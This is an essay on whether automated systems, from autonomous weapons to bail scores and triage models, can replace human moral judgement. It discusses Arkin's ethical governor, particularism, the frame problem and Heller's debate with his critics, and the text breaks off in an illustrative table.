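# Whether automated systems can replace human moral judgement in high-stakes decisions

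## What the question asks and where it arises

Automated systems take part in decisions about whom to attack in war, whom to jail before trial and which patient to treat first. An automated system is a machine that makes or carries out a decision by itself, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model. Many philosophers, lawyers and soldiers believe that some of these decisions need moral judgement and that only people have it. Others argue that people judge badly when they are frightened, tired or prejudiced, and that a machine that makes fewer mistakes should replace them.

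The disagreement is sharpest over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. In November 2026 a United Nations review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) expressed regret at this failure.

### One decision on a mountaintop

Fairly early in the war in Afghanistan, Paul Scharre was on a US Army Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border, watching for Taliban fighters coming across. Scharre, who later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes what happened in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), a public talk on his book of that name. At sunrise the team realised that they had little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of five or six came out with a couple of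 goats and walked a long circle around them, watching them. They heard the chirp of a radio and worked out that she was reporting their position. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave. When the men discussed what they would do next time, they thought they might stop such a person and search for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting her.

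The team had to judge whether the girl was a civilian or was taking part in the fight, predict whether armed men would come if she walked away, and follow international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which permits some shots and forbids others. A machine can do each of these tasks, well or badly, but none of them settles whether to shoot a small child.

The rule most relevant to her case is distinction. Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes in full, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. On the ICRC's reading, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Scharre counts scouting for the enemy as taking part, so he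 thinks the law would have allowed soldiers to shoot her. He also thinks shooting her would have been wrong, because she did not know any better and someone had pressed her into scouting.

Moral judgement means seeing which features of a situation matter morally, weighing them and reaching a verdict on what to do, as the team did when it left her alone. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes such judgements as the point "where thought becomes practical". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes in the skill an ability to notice when information is missing, and the Rangers' plan to search the next scout was a way to fill such a gap. The paper also criticises existing tests of language models for concentrating on predicting verdicts. The criticism is fair, because a forecast of what most Rangers would do helps with the moral question only if there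 are grounds for thinking that they would be right.

Scharre's stronger claim, that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed the girl, goes too far as stated. The rule of distinction forbids some attacks, but it does not require anyone to fire at every lawful target. A weapon designed to engage every lawful target would have killed her, while a more restrained one would have held fire, and both would have complied with the rule. Somebody therefore has to choose between the two designs on other grounds.

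A second duty, proportionality, makes moral judgement part of the law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state as a norm of customary law that no one may launch an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule therefore allows some attacks in which a commander knows that civilians will die. The commander must compare their deaths with a military gain, and there is no common unit for the comparison. Judging whether harm is excessive cannot be reduced to recognising a tank or a uniform, although *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that distinction sometimes can be.

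The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) lists precautions alongside these two duties, requiring attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm. Under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they acted, so a mistaken attack is not automatically unlawful.

### What "replace" can mean

In August 2009 another Ranger leader, Ray Ramos, was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he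 opposes letting the machine make the decision, at least in close ground combat.

A machine may advise a person by supplying facts, estimates or warnings, and the person then decides what to do. Few people object to this in principle, although the advice can strongly influence the decision.

In other cases, the system recommends a particular action and a person approves or refuses it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, explains how that approval can become a formality. Davidovic imagines a commander who tells a software agent, built on a language model, that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent chooses which sensors to task, how to reconcile conflicting readings, how much confidence is enough and when to consult a person. By the time somebody approves a strike, the software has already made the choices that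 explain why one truck was selected over the others. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement should be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of the outcome, and a signature at the end may not be a key part of either. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents, so the argument is about how the design would affect human control rather than how it has done so in practice.

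Finally, the machine may decide alone, which some weapons could do before the current debate began. Ships' Phalanx guns, which shoot down incoming missiles, normally keep a person in the loop, but crews can switch them to a mode in which the gun fires at anything whose speed, altitude and radar signature fit the settings. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that at least 30 countries had defensive systems of this general type. Attacks on people are newer. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, with software identifying the targets. The drones' maker said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." People still picked the place and time of that attack, so the machine decided alone only in selecting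 the individual victims.

Automated systems play the same range of roles outside war. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may consult a score that estimates the chance of a missed hearing or a new offence. How high a risk justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted is a moral question, and the judge can answer it independently or simply adopt the recommendation that comes with the score. If software detained everyone above a cut-off, whoever set the cut-off would have made that moral judgement in advance, for thousands of people they would never meet.

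Medical triage raises a similar problem. When patients outnumber ventilators, a model may estimate who is most likely to survive, but that estimate does not settle whether likelihood of survival should outrank age, need or place in the queue. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, cites organ transplant allocation as a decision where one would want to know whether a model is morally competent before relying on it.

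### Three objections and one reply

People who say that machines must not make such decisions may be making any of three claims.

The capacity claim is that machines cannot judge well enough. Ramos pictures a child crouched by a road in a war zone, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Critics of autonomous weapons add that a machine cannot recognise surrender, because that requires reading intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers the point about surrender well. The law protects a fighter who "clearly expresses" the intention, so a weapon needs only to detect raised hands or a white flag, which some existing platforms can already do. This answer helps less in the mountaintop case, where there was no uniform to recognise and the girl's status depended on a radio. Because the capacity claim is about what machines can do, better machines could make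 it false.

According to the agency claim, machines cannot act for moral reasons, however good their choices look from outside. On this view, a weapon that spares a child does not do so out of regard for the child. Whether the claim is true, and whether it should trouble anyone, depends on contested theories of what it takes to act for a reason.

The responsibility claim is that if no person chose the victim, perhaps no person can fairly be held responsible for the death. Scharre, in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, points out that the laws of war bind humans, who are legal agents, and that an autonomous weapon has no more legal agency than a rifle. The commander who launches the weapon might take responsibility, but *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), calls that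 "a mere pretense of responsibility" where the commander could not have foreseen the circumstances.

Writers often run these claims together. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes, which could be about capacity or agency, but the evidence Ramos gives (rubble, camouflage, civilians moving unpredictably) bears only on capacity. An international commission on military AI, which Davidovic quotes, defines human moral agency as making judgements about right and wrong "while retaining responsibility" for the resulting actions, and so combines judgement and answerability in one definition. But accuracy can fail while agency and responsibility remain. Ramos got the target wrong in 2009 and immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

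The comparative reply is that the fair test of a machine is how it compares with the people in these roles, and that it should have the job wherever it does less wrong. Those people also misjudge, out of fear, exhaustion or prejudice, and some commit crimes.

This is a strong answer to the capacity claim if the numbers support it. It doesn't address the agency claim, unless acting for moral reasons matters only because it tends to produce better results. It partly addresses responsibility, because fewer wrongful deaths leave fewer for anyone to answer for, but the remaining ones are as hard to answer for as before. The argument also needs a way to count errors. If we count only violations of the law as Scharre reads it, shooting the girl on the mountaintop and sparing her score the same, because neither is a violation. A comparison of error rates will register the difference only if whoever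 designs it has already decided that killing her is an error.

### Good outputs, good reasons

Suppose a weapon's software never fires at anyone under 1.3 metres tall. It would spare the girl on the mountaintop, but it would also spare a kneeling gunman, and it might kill a tall twelve-year-old out with the goats. Its moral performance in the girl's case is fine, because moral performance means producing morally acceptable outputs, however they come about. It lacks moral competence, which means producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The software spares the girl because of her height, which is not why shooting her would be wrong.

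Haas and colleagues, some of them researchers at Google DeepMind, pressed this distinction in *Nature* in 2026. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry as a "facsimile problem": a language model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter. May does not think that current systems have moral competence but allows that future ones might. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), however, argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence that language models reason badly about morality, though it grants that the relationship between performance and competence raises deep philosophical questions.

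Competence matters even to someone who cares only about results. No one can test a system on every situation it will meet, and a system that responds to the right considerations is more likely to do well in the untested ones. Haas and colleagues make this argument, saying that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale.

Some writers use "competence" in a stronger sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations from a stronger kind of competence that also includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. This stronger kind is close to moral agency, which here means the standing of a being that can act for moral reasons and whom others can hold responsible. A machine might be able to identify and evaluate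 moral considerations without being a moral agent.

Objections to machine decisions also differ in what would answer them. A consequentialist objection is that the machine will cause more harm, for example by killing more civilians or by starting a war when two automated forces react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. A deontological objection is that deciding this way is wrong in itself, even if it leads to less harm. The ICRAC essay contains both. It warns of an arms race and of unplanned clashes between rival systems, and evidence that autonomous weapons made war rarer or milder would weaken those warnings. It also asserts a human right "not to be killed on the decision of machines", which it maintains even while granting that a machine might in some circumstances tell fighters from civilians as well as a person can, or better.

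Such an objection need not be absolute. Someone can think that killing by machine wrongs the victim and still accept it if it saves enough other people. For that person, the comparative reply may outweigh the objection without refuting it, and there is still something to regret about each death. The responsibility claim can be a prediction about consequences, that armies may grow careless if nobody answers for wrongful killings. It can also be a claim that the families of the dead are owed an answer, whether or not it prevents another death.

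## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules or learned from examples

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was troubled that its users thought it was intelligent. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, about which tasks people should keep from computers. Just Tech's short account of the book, which has the same title, explains its distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation, so someone can in principle program it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In the bail example, the program decides by applying a cut-off score that someone chose.

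Weizenbaum accepted that computers could produce judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these might even be correct. He objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). This objection would apply even to a computer that got every case right, so it belongs with the agency claim, that machines cannot act for moral reasons. Weizenbaum also argued that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument depends on the state of the technology and would lapse if someone built a wise computer.

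Anyone who wants to rule machines out for good on grounds of capacity needs an argument that better technology cannot overturn. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offered one in 2015, in a paper on autonomous weapons. John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out in steps, which amount to this:

1. Moral judgement is uncodifiable: nobody can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
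2. Machines only follow codes, so a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could codify it.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

None of these steps is specific to weapons, so the argument would also apply to bail and triage. Its three proponents intend it to hold for all future AI and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". They spend most of their effort on the first premise and, as Danaher notes, rather little on the second premise. They also make an independent argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

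### A rule and its exceptions

The rule that one should not lie has a well-known exception, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where a friend is hiding. So we might add that people may lie to anyone who intends serious harm. In war that describes the enemy, and armies do deceive each other with decoys and false radio traffic. But the law of armed conflict forbids soldiers to fake a surrender in order to kill, partly because real surrenders would then stop being safe, so the exception needs a limit of its own. The original rule also hardly seems to apply in poker, although nobody playing intends any harm.

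The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives this pattern as the chief motive for particularism, the view that an action's moral status depends on how its features combine in a particular context and not on principles. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that the pattern has no end, because any set of rules, however subtle, will eventually meet cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person who wrote the rules need not have changed their mind, since on McDowell's account no formula could ever have captured their moral outlook.

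McDowell thinks a good person relies not on rules but on a sensitivity to what situations require, which works rather like perception. Even kindness takes more than a rule about sparing people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, and a kind person must be able to tell when. McDowell also denies that good judgement is always a matter of adding up reasons for and against. When a brave person sees that they must stay at their post, the danger gives them no reason at all to run, rather than a reason that others outweigh. McDowell calls such a reason "silenced". If he is right, software that adds up considerations with fixed weights would misrepresent such cases even when it reached the right answer.

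Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy generalise the point into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls holism about reasons. On this view, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the humour of a remark is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and a stronger reason than usual if the mood is too sombre.

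Even if holism is true, moral judgement might be codifiable, because the way context determines what counts as a reason might itself follow rules. McKeever and Ridge, two philosophers who defend principles, make the stronger argument that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. The comparison with perception does not settle the matter either, because a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, even though grammar may follow rules. The first premise is plausible but unproven. Danaher sees some merit in it but is not certain of it.

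### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, hoped that robots would commit fewer war crimes than frightened or angry soldiers, and he tried to write down enough of the rules of war for a weapon to obey them. In 2009 his laboratory had a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, running on a simulated drone. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it can veto the attack.

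Programmers first enter each rule as a record with a plain description, a source and a logical condition. The rule protecting cultural property, for instance, applies when the drone has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can alter without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for each mission go into a short-term store.

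When the control software proposes to fire, the governor turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a medical facility. It checks these against every prohibition. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which prohibition applies. If none applies, it allows the attack only if a rule requires it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The weapon would therefore not fire at every lawful target. It would not have fired at the girl with the goats on the Afghan mountaintop unless somebody had written a rule that required attacks on scouts.

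The last step is a proportionality check. Starting with its most effective weapon, the governor looks for the release point that would destroy the target with the least estimated death and damage. It then compares that estimate with the limit in a table that ranks targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity. The table permits no collateral damage for a target at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon stays within the limit, it vetoes the attack.

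In one simulated mission, the governor vetoed an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

Most of the moral judgement in that second attack is in the table, because the governor does not calculate the missing common unit for civilian deaths and military gain. Arkin's team filled in the cells with hypothetical values. In a real weapon, some official would have to decide in advance how much harm to bystanders attacking a convoy would justify. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that nobody outside the US Defense Department could say whether the department meant to use the design.

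### Telling which facts matter

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, objects that the governor skips the harder task of working out what is relevant. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Klincewicz explains it with Daniel Dennett's story of three robots, each of which has to fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and destroys the robot. Engineers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still deducing them, including that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot is designed to separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it blows up while it is still listing things to ignore.

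Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". People mostly solve it without effort. For example, a soldier deciding whether to fire does not first have to work out that the colour of the walls is irrelevant.

Klincewicz argues that an armed robot with an ethical governor faces a dilemma. If it works through every lethal consequence of an attack, it will sit idle like the second robot, and if it doesn't, it will be rash like the first. The danger of idleness seems overstated, at least for the prototype, which will finish because it checks a limited list of rules against a limited list of statements. But it could still act rashly. In the convoy example, the hospital, the flats and the taxi came already labelled. If doctors had opened a clinic in the flats that week and nobody had updated the map, the rule protecting hospitals would not have protected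 the clinic. Klincewicz calls this labelling difficulty the representation problem, and observes that Arkin obscures it by describing the scenario with verbs such as "discriminated". Arkin did concede that accurate target discrimination and assessments of military necessity in the field were unlikely in the near term.

Klincewicz does not think these problems are insoluble, but worries that solving them will take enormously complex software with bugs that hackers can exploit. This is a practical risk, not a limit on what machines can judge. Klincewicz also accepts that the frame problem may arise only for programs that apply rules of inference to symbols, and that networks that work by statistical association might avoid it. In 2015 sophisticated programs of that kind were "merely a promissory note". They are now in everyday use, so the second premise needs to be checked against them.

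### Learning without a list of principles

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, distinguish top-down designs, in which programmers code a moral theory into the machine, from bottom-up designs, in which the machine generalises from many cases. They class Arkin's full system as a hybrid because another module can tighten the constraints based on an action's effects. They respond to the complaint that nobody can define ethics in a form a computer could use by arguing that people also struggle to define expert play at Go, yet machines became experts at it.

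In the simplest kind of bottom-up training, a trainer collects descriptions of cases, x₁ to xₙ, and a human verdict on each, y₁ to yₙ. The network is a long formula, f, with many adjustable numbers called weights, w. It computes an output, f(xᵢ, w), for each case, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the total error, the sum of the gaps between the outputs and the human verdicts, as small as it can. Language models get most of their training in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of text, and developers then train them further on judgements of their answers.

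Nobody has to write down a moral principle at any stage of training, and the finished weights need not contain one. A given fact also need not push the output in the same direction every time, because the effect of one input in a network can depend on all the others. For example, a network could count a remark's being funny in its favour at a party and against it at a funeral. Holism, which is hard to capture in a short list of rules, is therefore no special obstacle for a network.

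If a code is a list of principles that someone could state, the second premise is false. A defender could reply that a trained network is still a code, since its program and weights are a finite set of instructions. This answers the objection to the second premise, but it makes the first premise much stronger than anything McDowell argued for. McDowell argued against the idea that a person's moral outlook consists of general principles from which verdicts follow by deduction. The claim that no finite mechanism could produce the right verdicts goes further than that.

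Particularists and their opponents generally agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect, so some function takes all the non-moral facts to the correct verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides also agree that this function would not count as a moral principle, because it would be hugely complicated, full of irrelevant detail and useless as an explanation. A machine can use a function that explains nothing, but it is uncertain whether a network of practical size could come close to this one by learning from the examples that people can supply.

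Brains offer another reason to doubt that judgement requires a list of rules. Churchland, in *Rules*, points out that many higher animals know what social behaviour their group accepts, though they have no language in which to state a rule. Danaher suggests that engineers might one day emulate a whole human brain in a computer, again without spelling out any principles. Someone could object that the emulation would not really judge, perhaps because it would not be conscious, but that objection would depend on a claim about what minds need rather than on the claim that morality cannot be codified.

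### What the objector can still say

Some critics say a trained network cannot exercise judgement because it still runs on an algorithm. Berry says that systems such as ChatGPT produce a computed decision, the result of logical functions flowing through code, and that this is clearly not judgement as we think of it in humans. But describing the small steps does not settle what the whole system can do, since people can judge even though no single neuron can. Although the objection may bear on whether a machine acts for reasons, it does not show that a machine's verdicts will be worse.

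Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to make a more technical argument against machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Passamonti recasts moral problems as "algorithmic moral questions" and concludes that the halting problem prevents these machines from reasoning morally.

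The theorem seems too weak to support that conclusion. It rules out a method that works in every case, but programs can still settle many particular cases. An engineer can also make a program answer by a deadline, as a triage nurse has to. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem in general either, so the theorem alone cannot establish that people have a moral ability that machines lack.

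The worry that a network only imitates verdicts is harder to answer. Suppose that in every training case the fighters wear uniforms and the civilians do not. One network learns to respond to whether a person is taking part in the fighting, and another to clothes. Both match every human verdict, so their training error is the same, but only the first has learned anything like the consideration that matters. The two would respond differently to a gunman in ordinary clothes, but such a case might not arise until the automated weapon was already in use.

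The comparison with Go is also least helpful here. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. There is no comparable test of whether it was right to jail someone before trial, so a program can only be trained on the verdicts of people, whether experts or crowds. A network that fits those verdicts perfectly will also copy their mistakes.

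An example McDowell borrows from Wittgenstein shows how general this difficulty is. Someone who has learned to add 2 writes out the series correctly as far as 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fitted both the ordinary rule and some other rule that diverges later. Any finite record of good verdicts leaves the same possibility open, whether it comes from a Ranger or a network. Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* applies Wittgenstein's point to moral rules encoded in machines, and places humans and conventional AI under the same theoretical account of computation. So the example gives no reason to distrust machines in particular, though it does explain why similar records may deserve different amounts of trust. People share bodies, upbringings and reactions, which usually lets one soldier guess how another will carry on in a new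 situation, while a network may carry on in a way that no person would.

The objection is therefore strongest in unfamiliar cases, although people do not always handle those well either. Some philosophers in the particularist debate describe moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances. Groff and Symons (2023) set a higher standard by asking whether a machine, such as an autonomous weapon, could in principle make the same judgement calls as Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, whom they take as a moral ideal. Few soldiers or judges meet that ideal, so a machine could fall well short of it and still judge no worse than the person it replaced.

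### What a test could settle

No experiment could establish that moral judgement cannot be written as rules, because if one list of rules fails, a better one might still work. Nor could an experiment settle whether a calculation that reliably reaches good verdicts deserves to be called judgement. Philosophers may go on disagreeing about these conceptual questions, but we can find out how good a machine's verdicts are without answering them. Tests can now show whether a given system detects the bomb on the wagon, ignores the colour of the walls, and still reaches good verdicts when there is no uniform to go by.

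Fair tests will be hard to design, though. If the particularists are right, nobody can write a general answer key, and graders will have to use their own moral judgement on each case. Graders who share the prejudices of the people whose verdicts trained the system will mark the resulting mistakes as correct.

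## The reply that human judgement is no better

Arkin, the roboticist who built the ethical governor, argued in *Communications of the ACM* (2015) that a robot would be an improvement if it broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he never expected one to behave perfectly. Soldiers have slaughtered civilians for millennia, which he calls an "unfortunate low bar".

The comparative reply can be set out like this:

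1. The people who now make these decisions often do wrong.
2. In at least some situations, a machine would do less wrong.
3. Whoever would do less wrong in a situation should make the decision.

Evidence can support or undermine the claims about people and machines, but the rule that whoever does less wrong should decide is a moral claim, which evidence cannot establish.

Arkin gives several reasons to expect robots to do better. A robot does not need to protect itself, so when it cannot identify someone it can wait, or move closer at a risk that no officer could fairly ask a soldier to take. It may eventually have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and it can combine information from more sources in less time. Its designers can leave out anger and frustration. It may also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks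 this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any crimes it observed.

These are reasons for hope rather than measurements. The point about self-preservation is the strongest because it does not depend on future inventions, but it assumes that the army would rather lose an expensive machine than risk killing a civilian, and an army with few robots might program them to shoot first.

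Arkin's conclusion is also narrower than the slogan that robots make better soldiers. He would use them alongside soldiers, not in place of them, and only for specialised missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. He would also limit them to wars between states, which excludes counterinsurgencies like the one in which the Rangers met the girl and her goats. He supports a moratorium until someone shows that robots can reduce civilian deaths, and he would not oppose a ban if it turns out that they can't.

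### Heller's tired recruit

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, develops this reply at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and acts on his decisions. Decades of psychological research suggest that nobody is like this in combat.

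Heller tests the point on a case from Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch thinks a soldier would understand the scene, while a machine might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller replies that machines are good at recognising toy guns if they look like toys, and can translate the mother's words if she shouts something like "put your toys down". He concedes that if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a person would be better able to see that the children are playing.

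He then changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or the game for an attack, and shoot.

Critics do need to answer this argument, but Heller makes conditions worse only for the human. A fair comparison would put a tired recruit and a machine in the same street. Heller writes that machines are "impervious to noise, heat, and time-pressure". Machines don't get stressed, but these conditions can still impair their sensors. Smoke, dust and bad light also affect cameras, and gunfire may drown out the mother's voice for a microphone as well as for an ear.

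Heller would permit the use of an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers. Where it would spare more civilians, he thinks the law would oblige armies to use it, because the first Additional Protocol requires them to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He doesn't think machines meet this standard everywhere. In 2025 he wrote that they might soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that they could take decades to become capable of close fighting in dense cities, or never manage it.

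### The exchange with Schwarz, Renic and Bo

In 2025, the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published Heller's article, ran two replies and his response. In the first reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, accuse Heller of analysing war "solely as an engineering problem" (Schwarz and Renic, 2025). They accept that soldiers are flawed, but object that Heller lists human biases as if they were faults in a device and then scores people on tasks that suit devices. They say the law of war was written for flawed human beings who can understand what it means to kill someone.

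Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that he is only reporting what psychologists have found. His better answer is that the law sorts people and things into opposing categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, mostly by visible facts. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A civilian who carries ammunition to the front line loses protection whatever the motive. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic", and argues that soldiers can comply with the law only because it rarely requires them to work out what someone is thinking.

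He is right about much of the rule of distinction, but his argument does not apply to proportionality, because no observable fact determines how much civilian harm is excessive. He says there is no reason to believe that soldiers make such judgements any better than machines, but that lack of evidence does not show that machines make them as well as soldiers do.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that machines' strict compliance with the letter of the law may clash with its humanitarian spirit, whether or not machines outperform people. Heller discusses an incident at Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed. They could lawfully have shot him but chose to frighten him away. Their sergeant was angry because the man's friends would now learn where the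 British trenches were. Heller sides more with the sergeant, since a spared enemy may later kill. As with the girl on the mountaintop, we cannot tell by counting violations of the law whether a machine would have done better or worse by shooting him.

Schwarz and Renic also object that Heller compares real humans with imagined machines, and on this point their argument is stronger. Heller had cited a company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy as evidence that machines recognise objects as well as people do. He had also cited another product's accuracy of nearly 95% as evidence that machines could tell real guns from toys. Neither figure was measured in a war, and Schwarz and Renic traced the second to a promotional video for a system that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. In his response, Heller concedes that corporate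 claims need "a large grain of salt" and relies instead on a prediction that machines will improve faster than soldiers.

That prediction is reasonable, and general remarks from 2025 about what AI could not do have dated quickly. The objection to the evidence still holds, because an army could learn little about how a system would perform in a smoky street from a perfect score on shop photographs. Heller argues that machines are easier to train realistically, since they do not sleep and nobody has to recreate the fear of death for them. But Schwarz and Renic point out that a system's behaviour can change because of small differences between the training data and what the sensors pick up, or because an enemy has deliberately tampered with it. Realistic training is hard for machines too, because exercises struggle to reproduce an opponent who has spent months working out how to fool the software.

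The second reply raises a problem for both sides of the comparison. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the international lawyer Marta Bo asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human targeting errors when statistics on the human errors are lacking. Bo adds that states have not agreed what error rate, such as 50% or 70%, would make a weapon unlawful.

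Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. These figures suggest that misidentification is a serious problem, but they do not measure how often soldiers misidentify targets. Misidentification could cause 70% of civilian deaths whether soldiers picked the wrong target once in ten attacks or once in a thousand. A machine with a known error rate of 5% would be more accurate than soldiers in the first case and far less accurate in the second.

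Heller replies to Bo that psychological research on decisions under stress indicates how soldiers will err, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He also says that uncertainty does not damage his argument, because "the burden will always be on the state" to show that its weapon meets the standard.

This concedes a lot, because if Bo is right that nobody has figures on human performance, no state can meet the burden of proof, and by Heller's own standard the weapons must not be used. A state that has the figures may keep them secret, and it will be judging a weapon it already wants to use. So the burden of proof protects civilians only if somebody outside the armed forces can check the evidence.

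In 2023 Heller had argued that critics needed to show that machines will *never* comply as well as soldiers. The two positions are consistent because justifying a permanent ban on grounds of capacity requires a claim about all future machines, while justifying the deployment of a weapon next month requires a claim about that weapon. If neither side can prove its case, the result is something like Arkin's moratorium.

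Bo also objects that few armies plan to swap soldiers for machines one for one. Most plan to combine them, with software proposing targets and people approving them, and the errors come from the combination. Heller replies that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements, and gives Ukraine as an example. He agrees that the combinations need study, but says we should want people out of the loop wherever the machine is trustworthy, because people may override its good advice.

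The comparative reply has a gap here, because a machine that does better than an unaided soldier may not do better than a soldier it advises. According to Heller's 2023 article, the combat system on the Vincennes correctly indicated that the airliner was climbing, and the crew ignored it. That is a good reason to make crews take such information seriously, but not yet a reason to let the system decide whether to fire. Arkin himself mentions software that would give soldiers ethical advice as another way to save lives.

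### A lower error rate with more victims

A machine could have a lower error rate than soldiers in every fair comparison and still cause more harm than the soldiers it replaced. The invented figures in this table show how.

| | Engagements | Error rate | Wrongful engagements | Correct engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 920 |
| Machines | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |

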